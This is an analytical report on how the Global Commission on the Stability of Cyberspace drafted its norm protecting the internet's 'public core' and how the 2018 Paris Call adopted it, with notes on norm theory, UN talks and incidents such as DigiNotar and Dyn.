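# Cyberspace norms drafted by nongovernmental commissions and adopted by states, with lessons for AI red lines

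## What a cyber norm is and how states come to adopt one

Cyber norms are shared expectations about what states should and should not do with computer networks. They are voluntary, and no court enforces them. Diplomats have discussed them at the United Nations since about 2010. In 2015 a small group of government experts agreed on 11 norms, which are still the basis of the UN's talks.

Companies, academics and private commissions also write cyber norms and then look for governments willing to adopt them. One proposal that was taken up unusually widely came in 2017 from the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace (GCSC), an unofficial body of experts and former officials. It said that nobody should damage the "public core" of the internet, roughly the protocols and infrastructure on which the whole network depends. Versions of the idea appeared in a French declaration in 2018, in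 an EU law in 2019 and, without the name, in UN reports in 2021. Scientists and campaigners now likewise want governments to agree on "red lines" for artificial intelligence, limits that AI systems, or those who build and use them, must never cross. The cyber proposal is nearly nine years old, which is long enough to check what became of it.

### Norms, laws and technical standards

Political scientists mostly use Peter Katzenstein's definition of a norm as "collective expectations for the proper behavior of actors with a given identity". Finnemore and Hollis (2016), in *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity*, break this into four parts: a group to which the norm applies; conduct that it requires, permits or rules out; a basis for calling that conduct proper or improper; and an expectation that the group's members share.

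Under one of the UN's 11 norms, known as 13(f) after its paragraph in the 2015 report, states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure, such as power grids, contrary to their obligations under international law. The group is all states. The conduct is refraining from such damage, so 13(f) is a norm of restraint rather than one under which states should take action. The basis is a political agreement at the UN. It is harder to tell whether the shared expectation exists, because diplomats can agree on a text without expecting each other to follow it. Finnemore and Hollis compare norms to paper money, which people can spend only because everyone believes it will be accepted.

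Unlike a treaty, a voluntary norm does not legally bind the states that adopt it. In 2021, the UN's Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), a forum open to all member states, agreed that norms do not replace or alter states' legal obligations and do not seek to prohibit anything that international law otherwise allows. A state that considers one of its operations lawful can therefore argue that no norm prohibits it. According to the OEWG, norms make states' conduct more predictable, reduce the risk of misunderstanding, and give states a standard for judging each other's conduct.

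American officials worried that a treaty would lock in bad terms, and preferred norms, which they considered more flexible. Russia and several allies have proposed a binding convention. Governments have argued in the UN talks ever since about whether to rely on norms or a treaty.

National law binds people and companies inside a country, and courts enforce it with penalties. Law and norms overlap a good deal. A law can create a norm, and advocates of a norm often want it turned into law, which is why the campaigners against anti-personnel landmines chose a treaty. A law can also exist without a matching norm. Finnemore and Hollis cite sociological research on intellectual property, which found that most internet users do not share the expectation behind the law.

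A technical standard is a specification that engineers write so that equipment from different makers can work together. TCP/IP, the set of protocols that machines use to exchange data on the internet, is an example. Finnemore and Hollis count such protocols as norms in a broad sense, though the UN uses the term more narrowly. Nobody has to use TCP/IP, but a machine that doesn't use it cannot join the internet, so the standard more or less enforces itself. Norms against cyberattacks lack this kind of enforcement, because a state can break one and its own networks will keep working.

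### The United Nations groups, 1998 to 2018

The UN General Assembly first expressed concern in the late 1990s that information technology could be used against international stability. In 2001 it requested the first of six Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs), which are small and closed, to study the problem. *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026), a history for the UN's disarmament research institute, traces the discussion of norms to the second group, which reported in 2010. That group found that states lacked a shared understanding of norms and recommended that they keep talking. This was a modest result, but *The (im)possibilities of addressing election interference and the public core* (Broeders, 2021) notes that it was also the first time the experts had agreed on what the threats were.

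The 2013 group went further and concluded that international law applies in cyberspace. Its experts treated norms as something to derive from existing law. The group that met in 2014 and 2015 separated the two, with international law under one agenda item and voluntary norms under another. It produced the list of 11 norms. Besides 13(f), the list includes a norm against attacking other countries' computer emergency response teams, the units that deal with security incidents. Other norms on the list cover things states should do, such as cooperating on security or taking reasonable steps to protect the supply chain for digital products. The experts recognised that states could develop additional norms over time. In December 2015 the General Assembly welcomed the report without a vote and called on all states to be guided by it.

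The process then broke down when the 2016–17 group could not agree on a report. Contrary to diplomatic custom, the American and Cuban experts both published statements about why. The Cuban expert accused Western colleagues of trying to militarise cyberspace, and the American accused some members of backing away from what earlier groups had accepted. Broeders thinks the main obstacle was disagreement over how international law applies to cyber operations, especially international humanitarian law, the rules on conduct in war. In *Responsible State Behavior in Cyberspace*, a briefing for the American Society of International Law (ASIL), Ponta (2021) adds disputes over self-defence and over countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps that a wronged state may take in response.

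States could not agree on how to resume talks, and in late 2018 the General Assembly approved two rival resolutions. The US-sponsored resolution created a new GGE of 25 national experts meeting behind closed doors, while the Russian-sponsored one created the OEWG, which was open to every member state and deliberated in public. Broeders puts the overlap between the two mandates at 90 per cent. Both groups agreed on reports in 2021. A second OEWG ran from 2021 to 2025, and a permanent body called the Global Mechanism takes over in 2026 with the same 11 norms on its agenda.

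### The opening for unofficial bodies

No UN group worked on cyber norms between the collapse of 2017 and the resolutions of late 2018, but academics, regional organisations, individual governments and multistakeholder groups (which include companies, engineers and civil society as well as states) continued the work. Attacks also continued, and since the 2015 report they had included one on Ukraine's power grid, Russian interference in the 2016 American election, and WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks of malicious software that spread across many countries in 2017.

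The way the talks failed probably helped them too. The diplomats had disagreed over law, but nobody had repudiated the 11 norms, and the experts of 2015 had expressly allowed for more. An outside group could therefore draft another voluntary norm without first settling when a state may lawfully hit back. The GCSC already existed when the talks failed, so their collapse did not produce it.

An unofficial commission is a panel, typically of former ministers, diplomats, engineers and academics, who serve as individuals, deliberate for a few years and publish nonbinding recommendations. In a well-known precedent, a Canadian-sponsored commission proposed the Responsibility to Protect in 2001. This is the doctrine that outside states may have to act when a government fails to protect its own population from atrocities, and the UN later took it up. Governments can still sponsor unofficial commissions.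 *Advancing Cyberstability* (2019), from the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, lists ministries from Estonia, Japan and Switzerland among the sponsors.

A government expert group, by contrast, gets its mandate from the General Assembly, consists of national experts, and reports by consensus, so a single government can block the whole report. If the group does issue a report, the participating governments have already accepted it. A nongovernmental commission's report lacks that acceptance, but the commission can still publish it when governments disagree.

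A campaign applies public pressure, whereas a commission mostly addresses officials and relies on the standing of its members and the quality of its drafting. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of nongovernmental organisations, sought to change the public's view of landmines as ordinary defensive weapons. It used photographs of injured children and the help of Princess Diana, and it won over governments, including Canada's, until there was a treaty.

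### How norms spread

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the usual account of how states come to adopt norms. Norms begin with "norm entrepreneurs", advocates with strong views on how others ought to behave, who work from an organisation and try to persuade governments one at a time. If enough governments agree, the norm reaches a tipping point. It then "cascades": other states adopt it even without pressure at home, because their leaders want legitimacy, want to fit in with their peers, or want to think well of themselves. The last stage is internalisation, when compliance is a habit and nobody debates the norm any more. The main example is women's suffrage. It took from 1848, when American campaigners met at Seneca Falls, until 1930 for twenty states to adopt it; some 48 more followed in the next twenty years. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest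 that norms rarely tip before about a third of all states have adopted them. They add that some states are critical, meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. A major producer of landmines, for example, is critical to a landmine ban.

Applying this to cyberspace, Finnemore and Hollis complain that most people drafting cyber norms treat them as products, as if the whole job were choosing the right words. In their view, it matters just as much who promotes a norm, where, and by what means. They name three means. Incentives are rewards and threats, and powerful states have plenty of both. Persuasion works through argument, and especially through framing, where whoever first defines the problem has an advantage. Socialisation works through a state's wish to belong to a group or keep its good reputation. Advocates can also "graft" a new norm onto an existing institution, as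 the United States did when it used the GGE, originally a Russian idea, to promote its own list of peacetime norms. A commission can offer almost no incentives, so it depends on persuasion, socialisation and finding an institution to graft its norms onto. The UN is the obvious candidate, since states that identify with it feel some pull from its processes, as Finnemore (2017) observes in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*. Finnemore and Hollis allow that failure may still be the most common outcome.

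Finnemore and Sikkink offer the one-third threshold as a tentative hypothesis and concede that nobody has a theory of why norms tip. The threshold also fits cyber norms badly. A third of the UN's 193 members is about 64, and the 11 norms passed that mark in a single afternoon in 2015, when the General Assembly adopted its resolution without a vote. It would be odd to say that the norms had tipped, because letting a non-binding resolution through requires very little of a delegation, whereas giving women the vote changes a country's elections. A count of adopters is therefore informative only once it is clear what they have done.

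### Four grades of adoption

"Adopted" can mean at least four things.

| Grade | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned | An official text refers to the norm or its substance without committing anyone to it | In 2021 the OEWG took note of states' proposals for further norms |
| Endorsed | Governments or organisations declare their support, without legal force | In 2015 the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the GGE report containing the 11 norms |
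| Enacted | Lawmakers give the norm binding force | The EU wrote data-protection norms into its General Data Protection Regulation, with large fines for companies that fail to comply |
| Observed | Those to whom the norm applies behave accordingly | Software companies disclose and patch security flaws under the norm of responsible disclosure |

A norm need not pass through these stages in order. Companies began disclosing flaws largely for commercial reasons, without waiting for a law. Enactment also does not guarantee observance, as copyright law shows. The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace (GCSC) uses "adoption" to mean acceptance, which is closest to what this report calls endorsement, and "implementation" to mean concrete steps such as writing a norm into legislation or military doctrine.

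The widest gap is between endorsing a norm and observing it. In September 2015 China and the United States agreed not to conduct cyberespionage for commercial advantage, and within months the G20 had endorsed the same prohibition. Finnemore and Hollis thought this might be a cascade in progress, but experts were already arguing about whether China had changed its behaviour at all. Even an insincere endorsement can be useful. The Soviet Union signed the human rights provisions of the Helsinki Accords in 1975 without intending to honour them, and activists could then cite them against it. A norm can also exist while a state openly violates it. Finnemore and Sikkink point to the American government's efforts to explain why it needed to keep landmines in South Korea, which would have been unnecessary if there were no norm against them.

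Observance is the hardest of the four to verify, especially in cyberspace. States rarely admit to their operations; the United States never formally acknowledged a part in Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges. And when a state doesn't attack, it may be because it had no reason to, not because of the norm.

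## How the public core norm was drafted

The phrase "public core" comes from the Netherlands. On 31 March 2015, the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy, which advises the Dutch government on long-term questions, presented a report about the internet to Bert Koenders, the foreign minister. Dennis Broeders, a professor of technology and society, led the project team. The English version of the report, *The public core of the internet* (Broeders, 2015), argued that the internet's core protocols and infrastructure are a global public good and that governments should leave them alone.

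The most important parts of that core are routing and the domain name system. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, which belong to telephone companies, universities, businesses and governments. Data travels in small packets that often cross several networks on the way. Each network announces which addresses it can reach to its neighbours, which pass the announcement on. Routers, the machines that forward the packets, use these announcements to pick a path. Networks mostly accept the announcements without verifying them.

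The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that routers use. The user's computer looks up the name through a chain of servers to find its address. Packets don't arrive if routing fails, and a DNS failure leaves the sender without an address to send them to. Someone who forges an entry in either system can divert traffic while everything still seems to work.

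Broeders thought that engineers and their organisations had mostly kept this machinery in good order, but that governments increasingly used it to control what people did online. Some blocked websites by tampering with the DNS, to protect copyright or to censor. Some wanted to fence off a national section of the network. Intelligence services and military cyber commands corrupted technical standards, built backdoors into commercial products and stockpiled undisclosed software flaws. The Dutch report counted all of this as damage to the core, because it leaves every user with a less reliable network. It proposed an international standard that would make the main protocols a "neutral zone", where governments could not interfere in their national interests. The Council hoped to spread the standard through the UN and through regional organisations such as ASEAN and the African Union.

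The standard was so demanding that, on a literal reading, a government would violate it by making internet providers block a gambling site through the DNS. A spy agency would arguably also violate it by keeping quiet about a flaw in a widely used router.

The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's *Statement on the Interpretation of the Norm on Non-Interference* (2021) credits both Broeders and an older source, the Internet Rights Charter of 2006. The charter came from the Association for Progressive Communications, a network of civil society groups whose long-serving director, Anriette Esterhuysen, later became a GCSC commissioner. The Dutch government took up the protection of the public core in its International Cyber Strategy of February 2017, the month the GCSC began work.

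### An unofficial commission with official money

The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace (GCSC) grew out of Dutch diplomacy as well. In April 2015 The Hague hosted the Global Conference on CyberSpace, one of a series of ministerial meetings. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a think tank, organised a preparatory session on peace and security, which stressed the need for a multistakeholder forum on international cybersecurity. According to the commission, much of the conference declaration drew on that session. The commission's first funders, found by the think tank, were Microsoft, the Dutch foreign ministry and the Internet Society, a nonprofit that supports the technical development of the internet. In August 2016 the think tank and the EastWest Institute, its partner in the secretariat, convened a meeting at the Harvard Kennedy School, where the planners settled the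 commission's goals, structure and membership requirements. The commission launched in February 2017 at the Munich Security Conference. Its patron was Koenders, who had received the Broeders report two years earlier.

France's foreign ministry, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency and Afilias, a company that ran domain name registries, joined the original funders as partners. Google and several conferences gave lesser support. The commission had a government advisory board as well as a management board, according to an organisation chart in ICANN's *Meeting with the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace (GCSC)* (2019), a briefing for the body that coordinates the DNS. The EFF, an American digital rights group, described the GCSC to its readers as an "official-sounding body" that worked outside any official international organisation. This was a fair description of its mandate, but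 ministries provided part of the commission's funding.

The 28 commissioners came from 16 countries. Nine were American, three Dutch, two Chinese and one Russian. Marina Kaljurand, a former Estonian foreign minister, was the first chair. Michael Chertoff, a former US secretary of homeland security, and Latha Reddy, a former deputy national security adviser of India, were co-chairs. Other commissioners had built or defended networks, including Jeff Moss, who founded the Black Hat and DEF CON hacker conferences. The commission's advisers included Vint Cerf, who co-designed TCP/IP, and Martha Finnemore, who co-wrote the standard account of how norms spread.

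The planners mixed diplomats with engineers because they thought that the arms-control community had done good work on norms, but that companies and civil society had contributed little to it and did not accept it. The commissioners therefore met alongside other organizations' conferences, such as Black Hat in Las Vegas, an ICANN meeting in Kobe and the Munich conference. The final report lists 14 such meetings. The GCSC also commissioned more than 20 studies, held hearings where researchers presented their work, and kept a mailing list of over 200 experts.

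The GCSC relied on hearings, briefings and an expert survey for its first norm, the 2017 text. It also received more than 23 written submissions, but they came too late for that text. It asked for them in two rounds, one on further norms that it published in Singapore in November 2018 and the other, in August 2019, on its definition of stability.

The GCSC began with norms that met what its members considered the most urgent needs, rather than first agreeing on principles and deriving rules from them, as one might expect. It later worked out what "stability of cyberspace" meant, which principles lay behind it and what framework would protect it. In the briefing for ICANN, it justified this order by calling norms a practical test of what needs to be done. Starting with norms probably also made agreement easier, because twenty-eight people who might have argued for years about sovereignty or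 human rights could agree on one sentence about internet infrastructure. The commission published this norm nine months after its launch and two years before its final report, so governments could use it while the commission was still at work.

There was a cost. The 2017 norm ends by referring to "the stability of cyberspace", a term that the commission had not yet defined.

### From New Delhi to the final text

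The EastWest Institute (2017) listed the public core among the commission's priorities for the year and announced a meeting in New Delhi on 20 and 21 November, alongside the next Global Conference on CyberSpace. A week before the meeting, Woodcock (2017) was still asking network engineers on a mailing list to fill in the survey, in a message titled *GCSC critical infrastructure protection questions*. Bill Woodcock was a commissioner and the head of Packet Clearing House, a nonprofit that supports the places where networks interconnect. He explained that his working group was deciding which infrastructure the norm should protect, while another was deciding what it should prohibit.

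In an exchange on a Swiss engineers' list, Bill Woodcock said that the Dutch foreign ministry contributed the phrase "the public core of the Internet". Packet Clearing House and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, contributed "the central forwarding and naming infrastructures of the Internet". The engineers' phrase is clearer, since it names only routing and the DNS. The commission kept the Dutch phrase, which needs a definition but is shorter and adds the idea that the core belongs to everybody.

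The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace published the text on 21 November 2017 as *Call to Protect the Public Core of the Internet*. The table compares its clauses with the Dutch recommendation of 2015 and the final version of 2019.

| Element | Dutch report, 2015 | New Delhi call, 2017 | Final report, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening proviso | None | "Without prejudice to their rights and obligations" | None |
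| Who should comply | Governments | "state and non-state actors" | "State and non-state actors" |
| What they should avoid | Any "intervention" | To "conduct or knowingly allow" harmful activity | To "conduct" or "knowingly allow" harmful activity |
| Threshold of harm | None | "intentionally and substantially damages" | "intentionally and substantially damages" |
| Object of protection | The core's "main protocols and infrastructure" | "the general availability or integrity of the public core of the Internet" | "the general availability or integrity of the public core of the Internet" |
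| Closing words | None | "and therefore the stability of cyberspace" | "and therefore the stability of cyberspace" |

Nearly all the changes to the norm were made between 2015 and 2017. Broeders had wanted to keep governments out of the public core altogether, but the GCSC allowed them to act there as long as they did no damage that was both serious and deliberate.

The GCSC also addressed the norm to private actors as well as governments. Packet Clearing House had originally wanted to protect civilian networks from government attack. According to Woodcock, the aim then shifted slightly, so that governments would also try to keep their residents from taking part in such attacks. The diplomats involved saw no "poison pill" in this, meaning nothing that would put governments off. The GCSC had in mind people whose conduct the law may not clearly permit or forbid, such as companies that want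 to hack back at their attackers. It did not expect to influence criminals, who it thought would ignore a norm if the police didn't deter them. By 2021 the GCSC was describing the norm as "largely orientated towards states" because, it said, states or their affiliates were behind the great majority of known cases.

The words "knowingly allow" mean that a government can break the norm by letting somebody else damage the core, if it knows about the damage. The UN's experts had used the same words in 2015, in a norm against letting others use one's territory for internationally wrongful acts. The GCSC's version covers damage to the core whether or not the act is unlawful. "Knowingly" excludes governments that were unaware of the damage, and the clause gives them no express duty to find out.

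The word "intentionally" excludes accidents, such as mistyped routing instructions, with which engineers fairly often break parts of the internet. The norm is less clear about what the offender has to intend. Grammatically, the activity must intentionally *damage* the core, so a government that broke the internet as a side effect of something else could argue that it had not intended the damage. Norm 13(f), the UN norm on critical infrastructure, also uses "intentionally", but it applies only to acts contrary to international law. The GCSC left out that condition, which makes its norm wider, and added "substantially", which makes it narrower.

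Availability means that the internet works, and integrity means that it works correctly. A flood of junk traffic that knocks name servers offline damages availability. A forged DNS entry that sends a bank's customers to an impostor's site damages integrity, even though no machine has stopped running. Damage to either can breach the norm, but it has to be "general", by which the GCSC means that the conduct has a substantial impact on the general population. The commission said that states supporting the norm may therefore still carry out operations that are "more limited in purpose and scope".

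Lawyers use "without prejudice" to say that a text does not change existing rights and duties. A government could have cited the phrase to defend an operation it considered lawful, such as one in self-defence. War was a sensitive subject, and Woodcock had told survey respondents to consider only attacks outside a declared war because the commission could not hope to do anything about wartime at that stage. The proviso was still in the June 2019 briefing for ICANN but was gone by November. The norm sounds firmer without it, but the deletion probably changed little because a voluntary norm does not change legal rights, as the OEWG later confirmed.

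### The room left for espionage

Spies can do a lot without breaking this norm. Broeders had wanted the core to serve all three aims of information security, confidentiality, integrity and availability, but the GCSC's text omits confidentiality. An agency that taps an undersea cable and copies the traffic without altering or delaying it has damaged neither integrity nor availability, even if it reads millions of people's messages. If it does tamper with something, it can argue that the effects were too small to count as substantial or general.

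The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace seems to have been inconsistent about small operations in the public core. Another of its norms forbids tampering with products before they reach the market if doing so could seriously impair the stability of cyberspace. In explaining that norm, the commission accepts that states may intercept and alter a limited number of devices for military espionage or criminal investigations, but it makes an exception for activity "within the basic infrastructure of the public core itself". Under that exception, even small operations in the core are suspect. The explanation of the public core norm allows them if the general population doesn't feel the effects, and a government would naturally cite this more lenient passage.

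Most of the practices that worried Broeders in 2015 therefore fall below the threshold or outside the norm altogether. One is hoarding software flaws, which the GCSC addressed in a separate norm. Under that norm, states should set up a transparent procedure for deciding whether to disclose the flaws they know of, with a presumption in favour of disclosure, but they may still keep some secret. Another is blocking websites domestically through the DNS, unless it affects the population at large.

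It is understandable that the commission made such large concessions. Woodcock thought that the effort pitted the United States, Russia and China, which did not want anyone to question their freedom to attack, against nearly every other government. A ban on spying in the public core would have lost the support of more governments than those three, because many middle powers have intelligence services too. But as a result of the concessions, the norm now permits much of what the Dutch report had set out to stop.

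### What belongs to the core

The definition of the public core came in May 2018, six months after the norm. Woodcock pictured its user as a military officer who would have to go through a list of targets and strike out the internet addresses of everything the norm protected. He feared that the officer would ignore a vague definition and look for loopholes in an exact one.

Woodcock's working group began with a survey of several hundred detailed questions, but few people had time to answer it, so the group shortened it. The results are in the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's *Report of the GCSC Critical Infrastructure Assessment Working Group* (2017), a set of slides for the New Delhi meeting. Woodcock asked about 17 kinds of ordinary infrastructure, from water supply to schools, and 11 kinds of internet infrastructure. In the internet group, the summary chart appears to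 rank routing first, followed by the DNS, certificates (the digital credentials browsers use to check that a website is genuine), and cables.

The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's *Definition of the Public Core, to Which the Norm Applies* (2018) lists four kinds of infrastructure, namely the systems that route and forward packets, those that manage names and numbers, the cryptography that secures connections and verifies identities, and "physical transmission media", which are mainly cables. It presents the list as following from a survey in which every category scored between 6.02 and 9.01 on a scale from zero ("unworthy of special protection") to ten ("essential to include in the protected class").

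That is weaker support than it sounds. If the lowest score is above the midpoint, the respondents wanted to protect everything, so the commission couldn't use their answers to decide where the core ends and had to draw the line itself. The respondents were also volunteers, some of whom Woodcock had found through engineers' mailing lists, so we can infer little from the scores about what governments or the public would have chosen.

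One respondent called the whole exercise a "gigantic waste of effort", no better than a sign asking burglars to stay away. Hendrik Jaeger, a member of the Swiss list, asked whether marking something as unnecessary to protect meant that governments were welcome to attack it. Woodcock admitted that low scores did imply this. He agreed that no civilian infrastructure should be a target, but said that a small organisation could not get there in one step and had to start with what most governments would accept. This is a sensible tactic, but governments may still read a list of protected things as permission to attack the rest.

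The definition includes some odd items, such as password managers, which store people's logins, and the services that let travellers use Wi-Fi hotspots from different companies. They seem to have been included because of how the survey grouped its questions. Respondents could give only one score to a question on "certificates and trust" that covered certificate authorities (the companies that issue certificates), password managers, Wi-Fi logins, logging in through Facebook, and spam blacklists. One respondent complained about this grouping, pointing out that good password managers keep a copy on the user's own device, so an attack on the company would be little more than a nuisance. The commission dropped Facebook logins and spam lists from its definition but kept password managers.

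In its final report of 2019, the GCSC expanded the four elements to six by adding software, meaning the source code and update systems of programs that run the core or that large numbers of people use, and data centres, including their physical security. It also widened "physical transmission media" to "transmission media", brought in mobile networks and broadcasting, and covered the systems that keep computers' clocks accurate. The list remained open-ended. In the 2018 text, "some experts" believed that far more deserved protection, and the 2019 text dropped the word "some". In its 2021 statement, the GCSC went back to describing four elements and cited the 2018 definition.

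The threshold keeps the norm workable despite the length of the list. It would be hard to attack anything online without touching some listed component, but an attack that does not affect the general population, such as breaking into a password manager to read one diplomat's messages, does not break the norm. The final report more or less treats the list as secondary. It describes the impairment of the internet as a whole as the outcome to avoid, and the listed components as likely targets for anyone who wanted to cause it.

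*Aligning the international protection of 'the public core of the internet'* distinguishes a layered approach to defining the core from a functional one. Roughly, the layered approach lists the parts of the network that deserve protection, and the functional approach describes what has to keep working. The GCSC used both. Woodcock's officer needs the list, but a diplomat deciding whether to protest will care more about the effect.

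### Four incidents

Real cases make the wording easier to judge. On 22 February 2008 Pakistan's telecommunications regulator ordered internet providers to block YouTube. Two days later Pakistan Telecom blocked the site by announcing a false route to YouTube's addresses, which sent its own customers' requests nowhere. The announcement leaked to the company's upstream provider in Hong Kong, which passed it on, and for about two hours much of the world could not reach YouTube.

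Routing is the first item in the GCSC's definition, and the false route damaged its integrity. But Pakistan intended to block the website only at home, so on the stricter reading of "intentionally" it did not break the norm. The loss of one website for two hours may not be substantial either. Pakistan's action would clearly have violated the 2015 text, because it used the routing system for national purposes, which Broeders wanted to prohibit, and disrupted access abroad.

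The 2011 attack on DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, is a harder case. An intruder broke in and issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google. Somebody could use that certificate to pose as Google and read users' mail while their browsers showed a secure connection. Investigators found that about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had encountered it. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar, which had also supplied certificates to the Dutch government, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

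The GCSC cites DigiNotar as an example of the disruption the norm covers and lists it among cases in which states or their affiliates were responsible, although someone claiming to be a lone Iranian hacker took credit. The attack was deliberate, and the definition of the public core includes certificate authorities, but it is doubtful that the damage was general. The people under surveillance were a large group but hardly the general population, and the attack was espionage, which the threshold was supposed to exclude. The best argument that the intruder broke the norm is that certificates work only if people trust them, so corrupting one authority weakens the system for everyone. A government accused of such an attack would answer that it was seeking some emails and did not intend to damage the internet.

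Of the four incidents, the attack on Dyn in October 2016 did the most obvious damage to the DNS. Dyn ran name servers for many large websites. Attackers flooded it with traffic from a botnet, a network of hijacked devices such as home cameras and routers, and for several hours many users in the United States and Europe could not reach Twitter, Netflix and other sites. The attack harmed general availability, but no state was involved. The GCSC thinks it was probably cybercrime or, since nobody made money from it, perhaps vandalism. In 2020 one participant pleaded guilty in an American court, where prosecutors said the group had been trying to knock Sony's PlayStation network offline. The norm does apply to non-state actors, but the GCSC itself doubted that norms restrain criminals, and the United States can't have "knowingly allowed" an attack that it went on to prosecute.

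In January 2011, during the protests against President Mubarak, the Egyptian government ordered internet providers to disconnect the country. Within hours the providers withdrew nearly all the routes to Egyptian networks, and most Egyptians stayed offline for about five days. The shutdown was intentional, worked through the routing system, and affected the population as a whole. Judged by the norm's wording alone, it looks like the clearest breach of the four.

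The commission probably did not mean to cover Egypt's shutdown. Woodcock's survey was about cyberattacks by governments, and the GCSC later wrote that the norm was mainly a matter of "moderating malicious state behavior". The internet outside Egypt also kept working. A government in Egypt's position would say that it had given a lawful order to companies under its own jurisdiction, and that the "general population" means the population of the world. But the norm's text is not limited to actions against other states. The UN norm on computer emergency response teams protects the teams "of another State", and the GCSC could have added the same words if it had wanted to exclude domestic shutdowns.

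## The Paris Call of 2018: the norm endorsed by states and companies

Less than a year after the New Delhi meeting, France put the commission's phrase into a declaration that governments could sign. On 12 November 2018, President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace at the Internet Governance Forum in Paris, an annual UN meeting of governments, companies, engineers and campaigners. Days earlier, states at the UN had voted to set up two rival groups on cyber norms.

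In the text published by the French Foreign Ministry, signatories reaffirm that international law and the UN's voluntary norms apply in cyberspace, and they condemn malicious cyber activity in peacetime. They also affirm their willingness to work together towards nine aims, including countering election interference and stopping private companies from hacking back. The second aim is to protect the public core of the internet.

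### "Prevent" instead of "should not"

The second aim matches the New Delhi text for 18 consecutive words, from "activity" to "Internet", so it keeps the commission's whole threshold of intentional, substantial and general damage. The drafters changed the words before that passage and cut the words after it.

The commission had told everyone capable of attacking the core not to do so. In the Call's second aim, signatories say instead that they are willing to help one another "prevent" such attacks, which does not require them to refrain from their own. A government that brought down a continent's name servers would plainly break the commission's norm. Critics could accuse a signatory that did this of hypocrisy, but they would have trouble finding a sentence in the Call that it had broken. They would do better to cite the preamble, where signatories condemn "significant, indiscriminate or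 systemic harm" to critical infrastructure and reaffirm the UN norms, which include 13(f).

The Call also drops the words "knowingly allow", so it doesn't hold a government responsible for attacks that the government knows about and tolerates. It makes prevention a joint aim, so no particular signatory has failed if the group does nothing, even though "prevent" can also cover attacks that a government doesn't yet know about. The Call doesn't define the public core either, although the commission had published its list six months earlier.

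These changes probably came from the format of the Call and not from any objection to the norm. All nine aims are things to do together, such as preventing, strengthening or promoting, and none is a commitment to abstain from anything. The Call treats commercial espionage the same way. China and the United States had promised in 2015 not to conduct it, whereas the Call's signatories agree to "prevent" it. Cooperative wording also suits a document meant for universities and software companies, most of which don't conduct cyberattacks.

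Whatever the reason, governments did not have to make the promise they like least, which is not to attack through the public core themselves. Broeders argues in *The (im)possibilities of addressing election interference and the public core* that a state may gain an advantage by keeping that option, and can't be sure that its rivals will honour a non-binding promise to give it up.

### How the phrase reached Paris

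The 18 words almost certainly came from the commission, either directly or through someone who had read its text. That text had been public for nearly a year, and the 2015 Dutch report had no such threshold.

The commission also had plenty of access to French officials. The French foreign ministry was one of its funders. Frédérick Douzet, a professor at the French Institute of Geopolitics, was a commissioner, and another French member, Hugo Zylberberg, was one of the chairs of its research advisory group. In January 2018 the commission met in Lille, where members discussed how to promote the norm to governments and companies (Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, 2018). The commission chose Lille because of a cybersecurity conference there, so the meeting is weaker evidence of this access than it seems.

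The best evidence comes from launch day, when the commission held a session at the Internet Governance Forum that ended just before Macron spoke. Rough live captions of the session survive as the Internet Governance Forum's *Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace* (2018). Marina Kaljurand, the chair, told the audience that the commission "was involved in the work" on the Call. A speaker for the French foreign ministry then thanked the commissioners, said that many of their ideas were in the Call, and described it as their text too. The captions give the wrong name for this speaker, who was probably David Martinon, the French ambassador for digital affairs. The session's programme, the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2018 Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace* (2018), lists him as a speaker.

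The speakers were congratulating each other in public, so one should discount their remarks a little. The remarks do establish that the commission helped draft the Call, though it was not the only contributor. The French speaker also thanked Microsoft, and Fortune (2018) reported that Access Now, a digital rights organisation, had helped with the drafting.

The rest is inference, because neither Kaljurand nor the French speaker said who had put the public core into the draft, or whether France would have included something like it anyway. Dutch diplomats may have asked for it, since the idea was already part of their government's cyber strategy. The French speaker said the ministry had backed the commission to develop norms that states could not easily formulate by themselves. France had thus paid for some of the work that it then adopted, so its endorsement is weaker evidence that the commission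 was persuasive than one from a government with no stake in the project would be.

Four days after the launch, the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace announced in *Global Commission Signs the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace* (2018) that the Call contained six of its norms, although it named only five. In a 2019 briefing for ICANN, the commission counted five of its eight norms. For most of them, the resemblance proves little about whether the commission influenced the Call. The commission had presented six of the eight to the public only in the month of the launch, so both texts may have drawn on the same debates, or French officials may have seen drafts.

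### Who signed

Fifty-one states signed at the launch, including every member of the EU. Japan, South Korea, Mexico, Morocco, Norway and Switzerland were among the other signatories, according to the World Economic Forum (2018). The Arms Control Association's *France Calls for Global Cybersecurity* reported that the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel did not sign.

The table shows how support grew. The figures come from Kaljurand on launch day, GZERO Media (2019) on the first anniversary, Broeders in early 2021, and the Paris Call's home page, *For trust and security in cyberspace* (2021), whose counter is undated.

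| Date | States | Other supporters |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2018 | 51 | 93 civil society organisations, more than 200 companies |
| November 2019 | 74 | More than 350 public and civil society organisations, more than 600 companies |
| Early 2021 | 78 | Nearly 1,000 organisations and companies |
| Latest count | 81 | 36 public authorities, 390 civil society organisations, 706 companies |

The Government of Canada's *Paris Call* (2020) gives a slightly different count of over 95 governments, probably because it includes regional and local authorities.

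Within a year the Call had passed Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold for a norm cascade, a third of all states. Governments then joined more slowly, although a cascade should have made them join faster. The Call gained 23 states in its first year and only about seven in all the time since. It seems to have quickly won over the governments that were inclined to sign and then stalled.

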